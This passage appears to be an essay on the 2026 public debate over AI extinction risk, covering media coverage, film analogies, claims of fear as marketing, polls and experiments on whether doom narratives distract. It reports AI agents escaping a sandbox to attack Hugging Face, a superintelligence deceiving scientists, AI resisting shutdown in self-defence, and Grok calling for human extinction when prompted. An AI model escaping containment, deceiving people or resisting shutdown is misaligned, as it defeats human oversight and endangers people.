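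The following Saturday, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay asking the industry to pace its development. He warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported his proposal. On Monday President Trump rejected the idea in six posts on Truth Social. According to Outlook India's *'Russia, Russia, Russia' Hoax*, he called himself "the Hoax Buster" and compared fear of AI with the "Global Warming Scam".

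Hubinger's estimate changed as it spread. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Hubinger and Coxon accurately, but the summary above the article puts the chance at more than 10 per cent "this decade". Hubinger's probability covered the next ten years, to 2036. Coxon had written that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but he gave no probability. The summary combined Hubinger's number with Coxon's deadline, which made the forecast considerably more alarming than either man's.

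Hubinger's figure had little evidence behind it. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* calls such estimates guesses that look mathematical because they are given as percentages. The criticism is fair, since there are no past superintelligences from which to calculate a rate, but it applies equally to people who dismiss the risk. Financial Express' *Apocalypse vs acceleration* reports that Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, sees "zero chance" that AI will end the world by 2030, an estimate that, unlike Hubinger's, leaves no room for error.

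Repetition helped too. In an interview for *Temerile privind inteligența artificială cresc la Washington*, by the Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV, the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz warned that hearing the same news repeatedly doesn't make it true. Most of the September coverage goes back to a few posts by two people at one company, so a reader who saw twenty articles should not have counted each as separate evidence.

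### A motive for every occasion

In the passages that newspapers quoted, neither Coxon nor Hubinger said why the machine would kill anyone. When an interviewer pressed Coxon for details, he mentioned two possible methods, a new virus or an attack on critical infrastructure. Other people supplied motives, which varied.

Trump wrote of a hoax in which robots "will be marching into our Cities, and getting rid of us all!" This sounds like disposal, but he doesn't say why the robots would want people gone. The columnist Rich Lowry is more exact about motive in The Patriot Post's *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2026), noting in brackets that Skynet turned on people after they tried to deactivate it, which makes its attack self-defence. But the rest of the column is about a "hostile superintelligence" that turns against humanity, as if hostility were what the researchers feared.

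PJ Media's *Hey, Siri! Why Would AI Want to Kill Humanity?* (2026) describes an X user asking Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI, whether AI would kill everyone. Grok said it had no such desire. When the user told it to argue against its own answer and to be "super harsh", it called humans "inefficient, emotional parasites" whose extinction was "the optimal path". Čapek's Robots also called humans parasites in their manifesto.

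Grok's second answer reflects the instruction it was given and the text the model was trained on. The columnist saw this, and compared the speech to *The Matrix*, *The Terminator* and an episode of *Star Trek*. When he asked ChatGPT instead, it described humans as possible obstacles to a goal and said that hatred need not be involved. He complained that this blamed people for their own extinction because they had written bad instructions, and scolded the computer for absolving itself. But a machine can be dangerous without being guilty, and on the technical account the fault lies with whoever gave it the wrong goal.

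The people most worried about AI usually fear that it will be indifferent to humans. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, told a reporter whose article appears in Bulgarian on Vesti.bg that a runaway AI needn't be malicious to wipe people out, only indifferent to them. In the same article, however, he imagines people trying to switch off an AI and the AI answering that it has decided to switch off the people. The reply sounds like a line from a film and gives the AI a different motive, self-defence, which is compatible with indifference but easier to remember.

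A journalist named Blake recommends science fiction over news for thinking about whether AI could sustain itself. He says the machines in *The Matrix* turn against humans because they desperately need a power source. In the film, the war has already begun when people blacken the sky to cut off the machines' solar power, and the machines' shortage comes after that. He turns a story about a war into one about competition for resources, which is closer to the technical argument.

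Vice President JD Vance used a much older story, Frankenstein. In remarks that week on the *All-In* podcast, which NDTV's *'Don't Build Frankenstein And Then Ask For Regulation'* quotes, he said that companies that had built Frankenstein were now asking for "a one-world governance structure". He said, "If you're building Frankenstein, stop," and added that if they couldn't stop, they should give other companies the tools to defend themselves.

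Vance uses "Frankenstein" to mean the monster and gives it no motive. In Mary Shelley's novel, Victor Frankenstein abandons the creature as soon as it wakes, everyone it approaches drives it away, and it takes revenge by killing the people he loves. This is the clearest case of retaliation among the stories people mentioned in September, but Vance wanted the part about the reckless maker and left the grievance out.

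### Fear as a sales pitch

Many critics think that AI companies benefit from their own warnings about AI. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball describes extinction by AI as a story that the industry has imposed on everybody else. Critics suspect several distinct benefits, and the evidence is better for some than for others.

The most obvious motive for companies to tell these stories is money. The New Republic's *Someone Should Maybe Do Something About the AI Apocalypse, Right?* notes that Anthropic was planning to go public that autumn at a projected valuation of $2 trillion, and argues that talk of a technology powerful enough to kill everyone excites investors. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won’t* says that slower AI development would also suit companies that were struggling to finance and build data centres.

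The stories can also help AI companies recruit, because people who believe their work could end the world also believe it is the most important work there is. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, says in Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* that the doomsday arguments are "sci-fi" and help the leading companies hire "certain types of folks".

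The best evidence that fear can sell a chatbot is an advertisement Anthropic broadcast during the football World Cup in July. Сизов (2026) describes it in *Екзистенційні страхи формують дебати щодо штучного інтелекту*, a Ukrainian translation of a Bloomberg report. The advertisement opened on a burning house, then passed through a mine and along rows of gravestones, while a worried narrator talked about the catastrophes AI might cause. Then the music lifted and a slogan about hope appeared. The advertisement frightens viewers in order to present Anthropic as the company that takes the danger seriously.

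Coxon had expected the accusation and wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt." His denial is weak evidence, but Big Technology gives a better reason to believe him. It argues that if the warnings were marketing, they were "a massive failure", because they led politicians to call for hearings and pauses just when both companies needed rapid growth to justify their valuations. Shares in Nvidia and two makers of memory chips, Micron and SK Hynix, fell sharply during the alarm. That fits the argument, but these companies are suppliers to the AI industry, so their share prices don't show what investors thought of Anthropic. Big Technology also notes that whistleblowers can benefit from podcasts and book deals, so Coxon may have had something to gain even if Anthropic did not.

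Part of the accusation is very hard to disprove because it fits every outcome. If warnings push valuations up, critics can call them advertising, and if they slow the industry down, critics can say that the industry needed a rest. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, complains in the Vesti.bg article that predictions of doom can't be falsified, but this account of the companies' motives has the same defect.

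The critics would have a stronger case if people in the industry had begun to talk about extinction only once they had something to sell. According to the Bloomberg report, researchers already saw their work as a gamble with civilisation before anyone sold chatbot subscriptions. New Humanist's *he who fights monsters and ai* quotes Altman in 2015, the year he helped found OpenAI, calling superintelligence "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". But people in the industry already needed to attract staff and donors, so the timing only partly answers the critics.

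AI leaders show their self-interest more clearly when they talk about each other. According to New Humanist, they tend to trust their own superintelligence to save humanity and are sure that a rival's will destroy it. In 2016 Musk warned that Google DeepMind could create an AI dictatorship, but he now says that people can trust xAI to build superintelligence. If his fear of the technology is sincere, it should apply to his own company too.

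Another suspicion is that the companies want rules that only they can afford to follow, which economists call regulatory capture. Digi24's *Dacă-l construiești pe Frankenstein, oprește-te*, a Romanian summary of a *Guardian* report, attributes this view to the companies' critics. Vance suggested something similar in Paris in February 2025, saying that AI companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors. By September 2026 he had dropped the charge against Amodei, calling him earnest and saying "it's not about regulatory capture". This concession is useful because Vance opposed Amodei's proposal and had every reason to question his honesty, though he based it on what acquaintances had told him.

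None of this settles whether the danger is real, since a company can profit from fear of a real danger, as smoke alarm makers do. Doubts about a speaker's motives are a reason to seek evidence from someone else. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023, was one such source. He told the BBC that more than 10 per cent wasn't an unreasonable estimate of the risk.

### Who let the agents out

The more serious complaint is that stories about rogue machines move the blame from companies to their products, since a company can't be blamed for failing to contain a machine that nobody could contain. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, says in the Bloomberg report that the Hugging Face attack was a failure of the sandbox, the closed environment that should have contained the agents. He thinks people are trying to pass that failure off as a sign that AI will become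 effective enough to kill us all.

Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI reasoning at the Santa Fe Institute, compared the incident with a wildfire in New Mexico in 2000 that began when officials lit a controlled burn without heeding the wind forecast. She blames the people who trained the models with methods that reward persistence and independent decisions, then failed to build a safe place to test them. She argues that talk of rogue agents breaking out of their cages suggests a kind of agency that the models don't have.

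The comparison is a good one, but it supports her opponents more than she acknowledges. A fire has no intentions, yet the officials couldn't stop it once the wind had spread it, and knowing who was to blame didn't help them put it out. A company can likewise be entirely responsible for a system that it can't control. Coxon's warning doesn't excuse the companies either, since he himself complained that they were behaving irresponsibly.

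OpenAI's spokesman said the incident had shown where safeguards needed to be stronger, and the company admitted that it could have reacted sooner. It did not use the AI as an excuse in its public response. Decisions by courts and regulators would be better evidence than press statements of whether stories about rogue AI help companies avoid responsibility. A company that blamed its AI in court would have to persuade a judge that no reasonable precaution would have worked.

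### Ridicule by comparison with films

People who take the danger seriously have the opposite complaint, that comparisons with *The Terminator* let everyone else laugh it off. When Trump denies that there will be marching robots, for example, he can appear to answer Amodei without mentioning anything Amodei wrote, because hardly any researcher predicts such robots. Yudkowsky and Soares evidently meet this reaction often, since they insist in *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, from If Anyone Builds It, that smarter-than-human AI "isn't a game or a science fiction story".

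Lowry's column shows how the comparison can substitute for an argument. One reason he thinks a catastrophe is implausible is that people have seen *The Terminator* and won't be foolish enough to give an AI control of nuclear weapons. Even if he is right about the weapons, that rules out only the film's route to disaster. Soares's runaway AI doesn't need them, because it does its damage by taking over land and energy for more computers.

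His better argument, which doesn't draw on films, is that an AI would need some way to act in the physical world, and people could unplug or contain one that had none. Eric Xing, who teaches machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University and has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, develops this argument in the Vesti.bg article. He says that making a lethal virus takes the right steps in the right order at the right temperature, and that one mistake ruins it. Designs for chemical weapons are already on the internet, he says, but the weapons are rare because laws and police control the materials.

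Thomas Larsen, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, replies that a superintelligence could deceive a person into doing the laboratory work, since scientists already ask AI assistants which experiments to run. This answers Lowry's point about hands but not Xing's objection, because the deceived scientist would face the same difficulties.

Soares and others who share his view say the details hardly matter, because a superintelligence would think of methods that people can't. A chess player who knows a grandmaster's record can be sure of losing to him without knowing which moves will beat her, but a superintelligence has no record. Xing calls the appeal to an incomprehensible intelligence hand-waving, acceptable in conversation but not as a basis for law. Coxon conceded part of this when he wrote on X that "it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios" and that he needed to work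 on it.

Some people who call these warnings science fiction mean that the story skips the steps between a clever program and eight billion deaths. That objection deserves an answer that fills in the steps. Others mean only that the story sounds silly, but in June 2026 it would have sounded just as silly to say that hundreds of AI agents would soon set up a secret message board and attack another company.

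Those who warn about AI also borrow from fiction when it suits them. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* says that the independent report on the Hugging Face attack "reads like science fiction". It describes agents apparently thrilled by their collective powers, but then notes that agents can't feel excitement. An X user whom Golding quotes went much further, writing that whatever a human being can imagine will happen sooner or later, and that *Terminator* is now a documentary series. By the same reasoning, every rescue in science fiction would happen too.

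The nearest thing to a count of how often people in this debate blame each other's views on films is *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026). The researchers used several language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's technology podcast. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. When they paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones from different speakers, the two contradicted each other in 82 per cent of pairs.

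One analysis sorted the premises behind each conclusion into definitions, current facts, forecasts, causes and values. On existential risk, the two sides disagreed mostly about forecasts and causes, and seldom about current facts. Yann LeCun, an optimistic AI researcher, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimistic one, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now. They disagree about, for example, how quickly it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

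These categories don't include the accusation that an opponent has watched too many films, and Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why people argue as they do. Their results therefore can't show how often disputants blame fiction, but they do show that the accusation would miss what these guests disagree about. Across all the topics they studied, speakers left about a third of their causal premises unstated. A machine's reason for harming people is a causal premise, and a listener who doesn't hear one may well assume the machine has the same reason as Skynet.

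### From the cinema to the statute book

A few political decisions have a documented link to a film. In June 1983 President Reagan watched *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer that then nearly starts a nuclear war. He asked his senior general whether anything like it could happen, and the review that followed led to a 1984 directive on computer security. Reagan's officials took the film as a warning about intruders, and the directive did not address machines that act autonomously.

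In 2023, a few months before he signed an executive order on AI, President Biden watched a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI. Bruce Reed, an aide who watched it with him, told the Associated Press that the film had given Biden more to worry about. Biden's staff were already working on AI policy, so the film can't have created his interest, though it may have strengthened it.

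In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, and Lieu said that OpenAI's model had got out of control. Senator Bernie Sanders also proposed banning superintelligent AI that year, on the grounds that industry leaders had admitted it was escaping their control. Kill switches are familiar from films, and Skynet's operators tried to use one too late, but Lieu and Sanders cited an incident and the words of executives. The Bloomberg report concludes that the language of catastrophe has moved from the industry into Congress, and says that the bills will almost certainly not become law this year.

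Senator John Kennedy's bill would have required safeguards against catastrophes caused by advanced AI, but Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, has already blocked it once. Paul argued that Congress might set the technology back by decades if it acted before understanding it. Trump's reasons for refusing new rules are also ordinary political ones. According to the Otago Daily Times' *'Very negative forces' raising concerns over AI*, he told reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins AI wins" and that America was ahead of China. He mocked the marching robots, but his policy would be the same without them.

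Vance's position is less clear. Galbraith (2026), in *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, regards his half-sceptical stance as an act, and as a model for Republicans who want to move beyond Trumpism. Whatever his reasons, his advice to "stop" is odd because his government refuses to make anyone do so. Each company can reply that its rivals would carry on, which is why Amodei wanted governments to coordinate a slowdown.

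The administration had begun to take the danger more seriously before any of this. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported in May 2026 that officials who had all but sneered at AI safety a year earlier were reconsidering because of a new AI model. *The Terminator*, released in 1984, had apparently not persuaded them.

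## What the public fears and how stories change opinion

Pollsters have found plenty of worry about AI, but it is harder to tell what people think AI will do to them. In 2019 Cave, Coughlan and Dihal tried to separate these fears in *Scary Robots*, a survey of the British public. The answers on obsolescence and uprising are now mainly of historical interest, because they predate ChatGPT and the survey described both fears ambiguously.

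More recent polls cover extinction, jobs and politics, but mostly in separate surveys with different wording. Nearly all of them are American.

### How many people expect extinction

Public First, a London research firm, surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026, when Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay were in the news. Sixty-three per cent saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity: 17 per cent thought it almost certainly would, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent saw a moderate risk (The Blaze, *Poll*, 2026). Another 22 per cent saw a very small risk or none (Landymore, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 2026).

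Landymore's title exaggerates the result, since people can see a moderate risk without being terrified. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) understates the result in its summary, reporting that about two-thirds of respondents "warn of moderate risk". Only 26 per cent chose that answer, and 37 per cent chose a higher level of risk.

The reports also disagree about what the most pessimistic 17 per cent believed. The Blaze says they thought AI almost certainly *will* destroy humanity, while Landymore says they were almost certain that it *could*. The difference is large, because almost everyone would agree that an asteroid could destroy humanity, but hardly anyone expects it to. Politico's summary, quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, also uses "could", so the milder reading of the 63 per cent is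 safer.

Many voters on both sides share the fear. Landymore reports that 60 per cent of people who voted for Donald Trump in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk, as did 70 per cent of Kamala Harris voters. Trump posted his messages about a hoax midway through the fieldwork, so the poll is a poor guide to whether he changed his supporters' minds. Only 26 per cent of respondents thought AI leaders were warning of extinction as a marketing stunt, which suggests that this suspicion is more common among commentators than among the public.

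Two other polls from 2026 produced very different figures. Jain's *NEW POLL* (2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine *The Argument*, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a national sample of adults.

| Poll | Date | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain | 29 May to 3 June | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
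| Politico | 13 to 15 September | There is at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

One person with a fixed opinion could give all the answers in this table, so it doesn't show that fear rose steeply over the summer. A voter who believes there is a 10 per cent chance that AI will wipe out humanity could truthfully say that extinction isn't likely, that the risk is moderate, and that she is very concerned about it. The Hugging Face attack and the September alarm may well have increased fear, but showing this would require asking the same question before and after them.

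Fear of extinction also has little effect on what people want politicians to work on. In Jain's poll, only 6 per cent of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and 25 per cent thought extinction was likely but didn't name it. More than nine in ten of the voters who expected extinction put two other issues first. According to Jain's headline, these voters "don't care", but that overstates the result. A woman who can't pay her rent may put housing and wages first and still care a great deal about extinction, and she may doubt that her vote could prevent it.

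### Jobs and the loss of purpose

The Pew Research Center, a polling organisation in Washington, surveyed 3,488 American adults from 22 to 28 June 2026 and published the results in August. Pew asked whether AI would lead to more jobs, fewer jobs or not much difference in the United States over the next 20 years, and respondents could also say they weren't sure (Pew Research Center, 2026). McClain and Park (2026) report in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* that 71 per cent expected fewer jobs, up from 64 per cent in 2024, and that only 5 per cent expected more.

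TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* presented Pew's results as showing that job replacement is people's "number one fear". But Pew's published questions don't rank fears, and the question about jobs covers what people expect, not how they feel. Someone who hopes to retire early might expect fewer jobs and not mind.

Pew's figures by age also make it doubtful that jobs explain most of the worry. In the same survey, Pew asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more concerned than excited.

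| Age | Expect fewer jobs | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 73% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 74% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 72% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 63% | 59% |

People over 65 were the least likely to expect job losses and the most likely to be more concerned than excited. Most are past working age, so many must be concerned about something other than their own jobs, and some may be worried about their grandchildren's. Among adults under 30, the shares who expect fewer jobs and who are more concerned than excited have both risen sharply since 2024, when they were 61 per cent and 39 per cent.

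Job loss isn't always the most common worry about AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland). Overall, 60 per cent worried about AI's effect on relationships and 57 per cent about its effect on jobs. The paper also cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 71 per cent of Americans were concerned that AI would permanently put too many people out of work, and 77 per cent worried that somebody could use it to stir up political chaos.

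More Americans expect AI to reduce job opportunities than fear losing their own jobs to it. Government Technology's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026) reports that in a Quinnipiac poll in March 2026, 70 per cent expected fewer job opportunities, while 30 per cent feared that AI would make their own job obsolete, up from 21 per cent a year earlier. Both groups could be right if, for example, AI were about to eliminate three in every ten jobs.

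None of these questions is about obsolescence in the strict sense, which goes well beyond a shortage of jobs. The closest question comes from Elon University in North Carolina. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 64 per cent of respondents in May 2026 thought AI would undermine people's sense of purpose and meaning by "replacing human beings in most tasks". The other 36 per cent preferred the statement that AI would help people find greater purpose by "freeing human beings from most routine tasks".

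The gloomy statement is about AI that takes over most tasks, while the cheerful one is about AI that takes over only routine tasks. Respondents who think the more limited AI would be good for people, but expect the more powerful one, have no suitable answer. They might choose the gloomy statement because its forecast of what AI will do seems more accurate to them. Rainie and Anderson also describe their respondents sometimes as American adults and sometimes as adult users of large language models. By their own figures, only 65 per cent of adults had used such a model in the past week, so the two groups could have quite different opinions.

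### AI in the list of American fears

Chapman University in California asks Americans every year how afraid they are of many things, from flu to biological warfare. Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, a Greek report on the 2026 survey, says that the research organisation NORC interviewed 1,221 adults online from 7 to 21 April. Of these, 51.9 per cent were afraid or very afraid of AI harming the political process, making it the third most common fear, after corrupt officials (61.1 per cent) and American involvement in another world war (58 per cent). AI harming the economy came seventh, at 49.7 per cent.

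Chapman published these results in October, but the interviews took place about three months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and five months before Coxon resigned. Next year's survey will be the first to show how those events affected public fear.

The exact ranks mean little. Popular Science's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is a top 10 fear* reports a margin of error of 3.79 percentage points, which leaves the order from third to tenth uncertain. Fear of AI harming politics, for example, was only a tenth of a point ahead of fear of a loved one becoming seriously ill.

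Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025) lists fear of AI replacing people in the workforce at 49.2 per cent, although Popular Science also repeats a claim that Chapman first included questions about AI in 2026. That fear missed the top ten in 2025, but fear of AI's effect on the economy ranked seventh in 2026 with almost the same share, 49.7 per cent. The leading fear, corrupt officials, fell from 69.1 to 61.1 per cent over the same year. AI may therefore have entered the top ten because Chapman added new questions about it and people became less afraid of other things, rather than because they became more afraid of AI.

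Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026) reports that AI replacing people at work was still among Americans' top 25 fears in 2026, as was AI harming personal relationships. Among people who used AI at least once a week, 46 per cent feared its effect on politics, compared with 55 per cent of people who never used it. Familiarity might reduce fear, but frightened people might also avoid using AI, and the survey can't separate the two.

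### Whether people expect a hostile machine

A person who fears that AI will harm politics may be worried about how other people will use it, such as a candidate who fakes a video of a rival. In September 2026, Quinnipiac asked respondents whether they were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. Fifty-two per cent chose people and 33 per cent chose AI agents. Another 2 per cent volunteered that there would be no harm, and 12 per cent gave no opinion.

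CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. Quinnipiac's figure was only a third, but its question measured whether people worry more about this or about human misuse. Somebody who worries more about misuse can still worry about machines acting alone.

None of the polls described here shows why people think an AI would harm them. The 33 per cent who were more concerned about autonomous agents might imagine AM taking revenge, Skynet defending itself, or a well-meaning system destroying something while pursuing a badly chosen goal. An earlier CBS News poll covered the motives of AI companies, but not of AI itself. The reasons respondents saw for these companies encouraging people to use AI ranged from making everyday tasks easier to replacing human workers altogether. The politeness surveys came close to showing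 why people fear AI, because respondents could say that they were guarding against a robot uprising, but they did not have to say what the robots would be angry about.

A pollster could fill this gap with one extra question, asking people who say they fear autonomous AI why it might attack. The options could include revenge for mistreatment, fear of being switched off, contempt for useless humans, and a goal that people happen to obstruct, as well as "no reason" and "I've never thought about it." If many chose the last option, that would suggest that films have given people an image of the danger without an explanation of it.

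Beliefs about consciousness matter here because people who think a chatbot can suffer have a reason to expect it to bear a grudge. Polls on legal rights don't necessarily measure this belief. The Lion's *Poll* (2026) reports on a survey by the firm Noble Predictive Insights from 1 to 4 June 2026, in which 77 per cent of registered voters thought people should always treat AI as a tool under human control. Only 11 per cent thought advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood, and about 12 per cent weren't sure. Support for eligibility was highest among people aged 18 to 29 (21 per cent) and Black respondents (24 per cent).

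The 11 per cent is not an estimate of how many people think chatbots are conscious. A voter might believe that a chatbot has feelings and still want it kept under control, just as farmers own animals that they know can feel pain. Another might support legal personhood for a system with no feelings, since companies are already legal persons. Respondents also could not choose anything in between, such as a ban on cruelty to AI without any right to own property or sue. To find out what people believe about AI consciousness, pollsters have to ask directly whether AI has experiences, and specify whether they mean today's chatbots or future machines.

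### The distraction claim

Many critics of stories about superintelligence claim that talk of AI catastrophe draws public concern away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and fake pornographic images of real people. The best-known statement of this claim is a 2023 editorial in the scientific journal *Nature*. *Big bang, low bar*, which argues against the editorial, quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

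*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee in the British parliament said exaggerated apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, an interview study, one expert says that vivid thought experiments make superintelligence "a very easy thing to talk about", but that this doesn't make it the greatest risk.

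The claim that talk of existential risk distracts people from present harms depends on a causal link that its supporters often leave out. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) formalizes the argument in two steps. Talk of existential risk has effects such as more hype and investment in AI and more prominence for technology executives, and these effects draw attention away from present harms. The paper doubts both steps. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and the rapid development that followed may have caused the talk of extinction, not the other way round. Even if the talk did bring in money, that wouldn't prove that anyone had stopped dealing with present harms.

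The paper accepts that some kinds of talk could distract from present harms. For example, an executive might discuss only imaginary future systems in abstract terms and explicitly play down the harm his company's products do now. On this view, whether a warning distracts depends on what else the speaker says, so it would be a mistake to judge all talk of extinction together.

### Three experiments with headlines

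Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim on individuals in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in total: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part in more than one.

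In each experiment, one group saw five headlines, each with a short introductory text, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group saw five about AI's immediate harms, a third saw five about its benefits, and a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that differences in the writing wouldn't affect the results.

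The participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. For "capability", they rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing the described issue". For "likelihood", they rated how likely each outcome was within the next ten years, and for "impact", how significant it would be. If the distraction claim is right, people who had just read about extinction should have given immediate harms lower ratings.

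| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect of headlines about existential risk | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
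| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the chance of finding an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference, and researchers usually want it to be below 0.05. The study had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if the headlines had no effect, an average of three or four of the 69 tests would fall below 0.05 by luck, so Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the P values upwards.

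The headlines about extinction made people somewhat more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Most ratings of immediate harm also rose slightly, the opposite of what the distraction claim predicts, although only one of these increases was statistically reliable. Reading that AI is dangerous in one way may make people a little more ready to believe it is dangerous in others.

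The exception is the result from May, when people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after adjustment. Relative to the length of the scale, it was about two-thirds as large as the effect on fear of catastrophe that the paper treats as its clearest finding, so it would matter if it were real.

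The June experiment is the main reason to doubt that it is. It was larger, and the same rating rose by 0.11 points. A rough calculation from the unadjusted P value of 0.45 suggests that the June data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a fall of 0.42 looks unlikely. But the experiments differed. Half the May participants were British, and each May participant rated one statement of each kind, while June participants rated all of them. The paper's title says flatly that these narratives don't distract, but its text reports only that there is no "consistent evidence" that they do.

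In every group, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. Even people who take extinction seriously could be expected to answer this way, since biased AI already exists and the likelihood question covered only the next ten years. It is stranger that participants rated the impact of existential and immediate harms about equally, since few people can think human extinction would be no worse than a wave of misinformation. But someone who had given misinformation nine out of ten would have almost no room left on the scale to show how much worse extinction would be.

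The method also has a weakness that more participants wouldn't fix. Distracted people usually stop thinking about the thing they're distracted from, but asking participants to rate the danger of biased AI makes them think about it. A better test of distraction might first ask people to list their worries about AI, without suggesting any, and then count how many of those who had read about extinction mentioned present harms.

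### Why concern is different from attention

Hoes and Gilardi's results are good evidence against the idea that a person has a fixed amount of worry, so that more fear of extinction leaves less for everything else. They are much weaker evidence about newspapers and legislatures, which have fixed amounts of space and time. An editor with one front page and one reporter who understands AI has to choose between covering extinction and covering biased AI, even if readers rate their worry about both at nine out of ten.

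Suppose a newspaper publishes ten articles about AI each week, eight on present harms and two on extinction. After an alarm like the one in September 2026, it might publish twenty, with eight on present harms and twelve on extinction. The share about present harms would fall from 80 to 40 per cent, but readers could learn as much about those harms as before. If the newspaper instead kept to ten articles and seven were about extinction, it would publish three on present harms, five fewer than before. Its readers might be just as worried about biased AI as they were previously, so a survey of their concern would not detect the loss.

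The same applies to a parliamentary committee with time for four hearings, or a foundation with a fixed research budget. A minister could also spend the year on superintelligence because an AI company's chief executive asked for a meeting, without public opinion playing any part. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on describing AI in human terms, concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's study counts against a simple version of the claim about individuals but leaves open what happens to political agendas, funding, expertise and regulation. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues' view that influential plans for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around harms that researchers have already documented.

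Hoes makes a suitably limited claim in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that the discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of" alertness to present ones. To support a stronger claim, researchers would have to count articles, hearings and grants before and after a major warning, and compare them with what would have happened without it.

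The claim is hard to judge from examples. On the day Politico published its poll figures on extinction, the Associated Press published a poll about AI's environmental effects, in which about 60 per cent of Americans supported limits on new data centres. Common Dreams covered both in the same article. The extinction poll may have drawn readers to the environmental one or kept it out of the headline.

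### Which warnings people find persuasive

Some campaigners who believe that AI could cause extinction have concluded that they should talk about other things. Trippenbach and colleagues make this case in "From Catastrophic to Concrete". They want the public to demand rules for AI and tested which messages might achieve this. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, one for Blue State and one for the Centre for Future Generations, all of which are campaign or advocacy groups.

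In a survey on 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 Americans compared 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time seeing four messages and picking the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. A message got a high score if people often picked it as most likely to make them act and seldom as least likely.

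Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and those about inequality, mental health and existential risk did worst, with existential risk last overall. In the paper's detailed results, existential risk ranked last or second to last for most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the summary says it came last "across all demographics".

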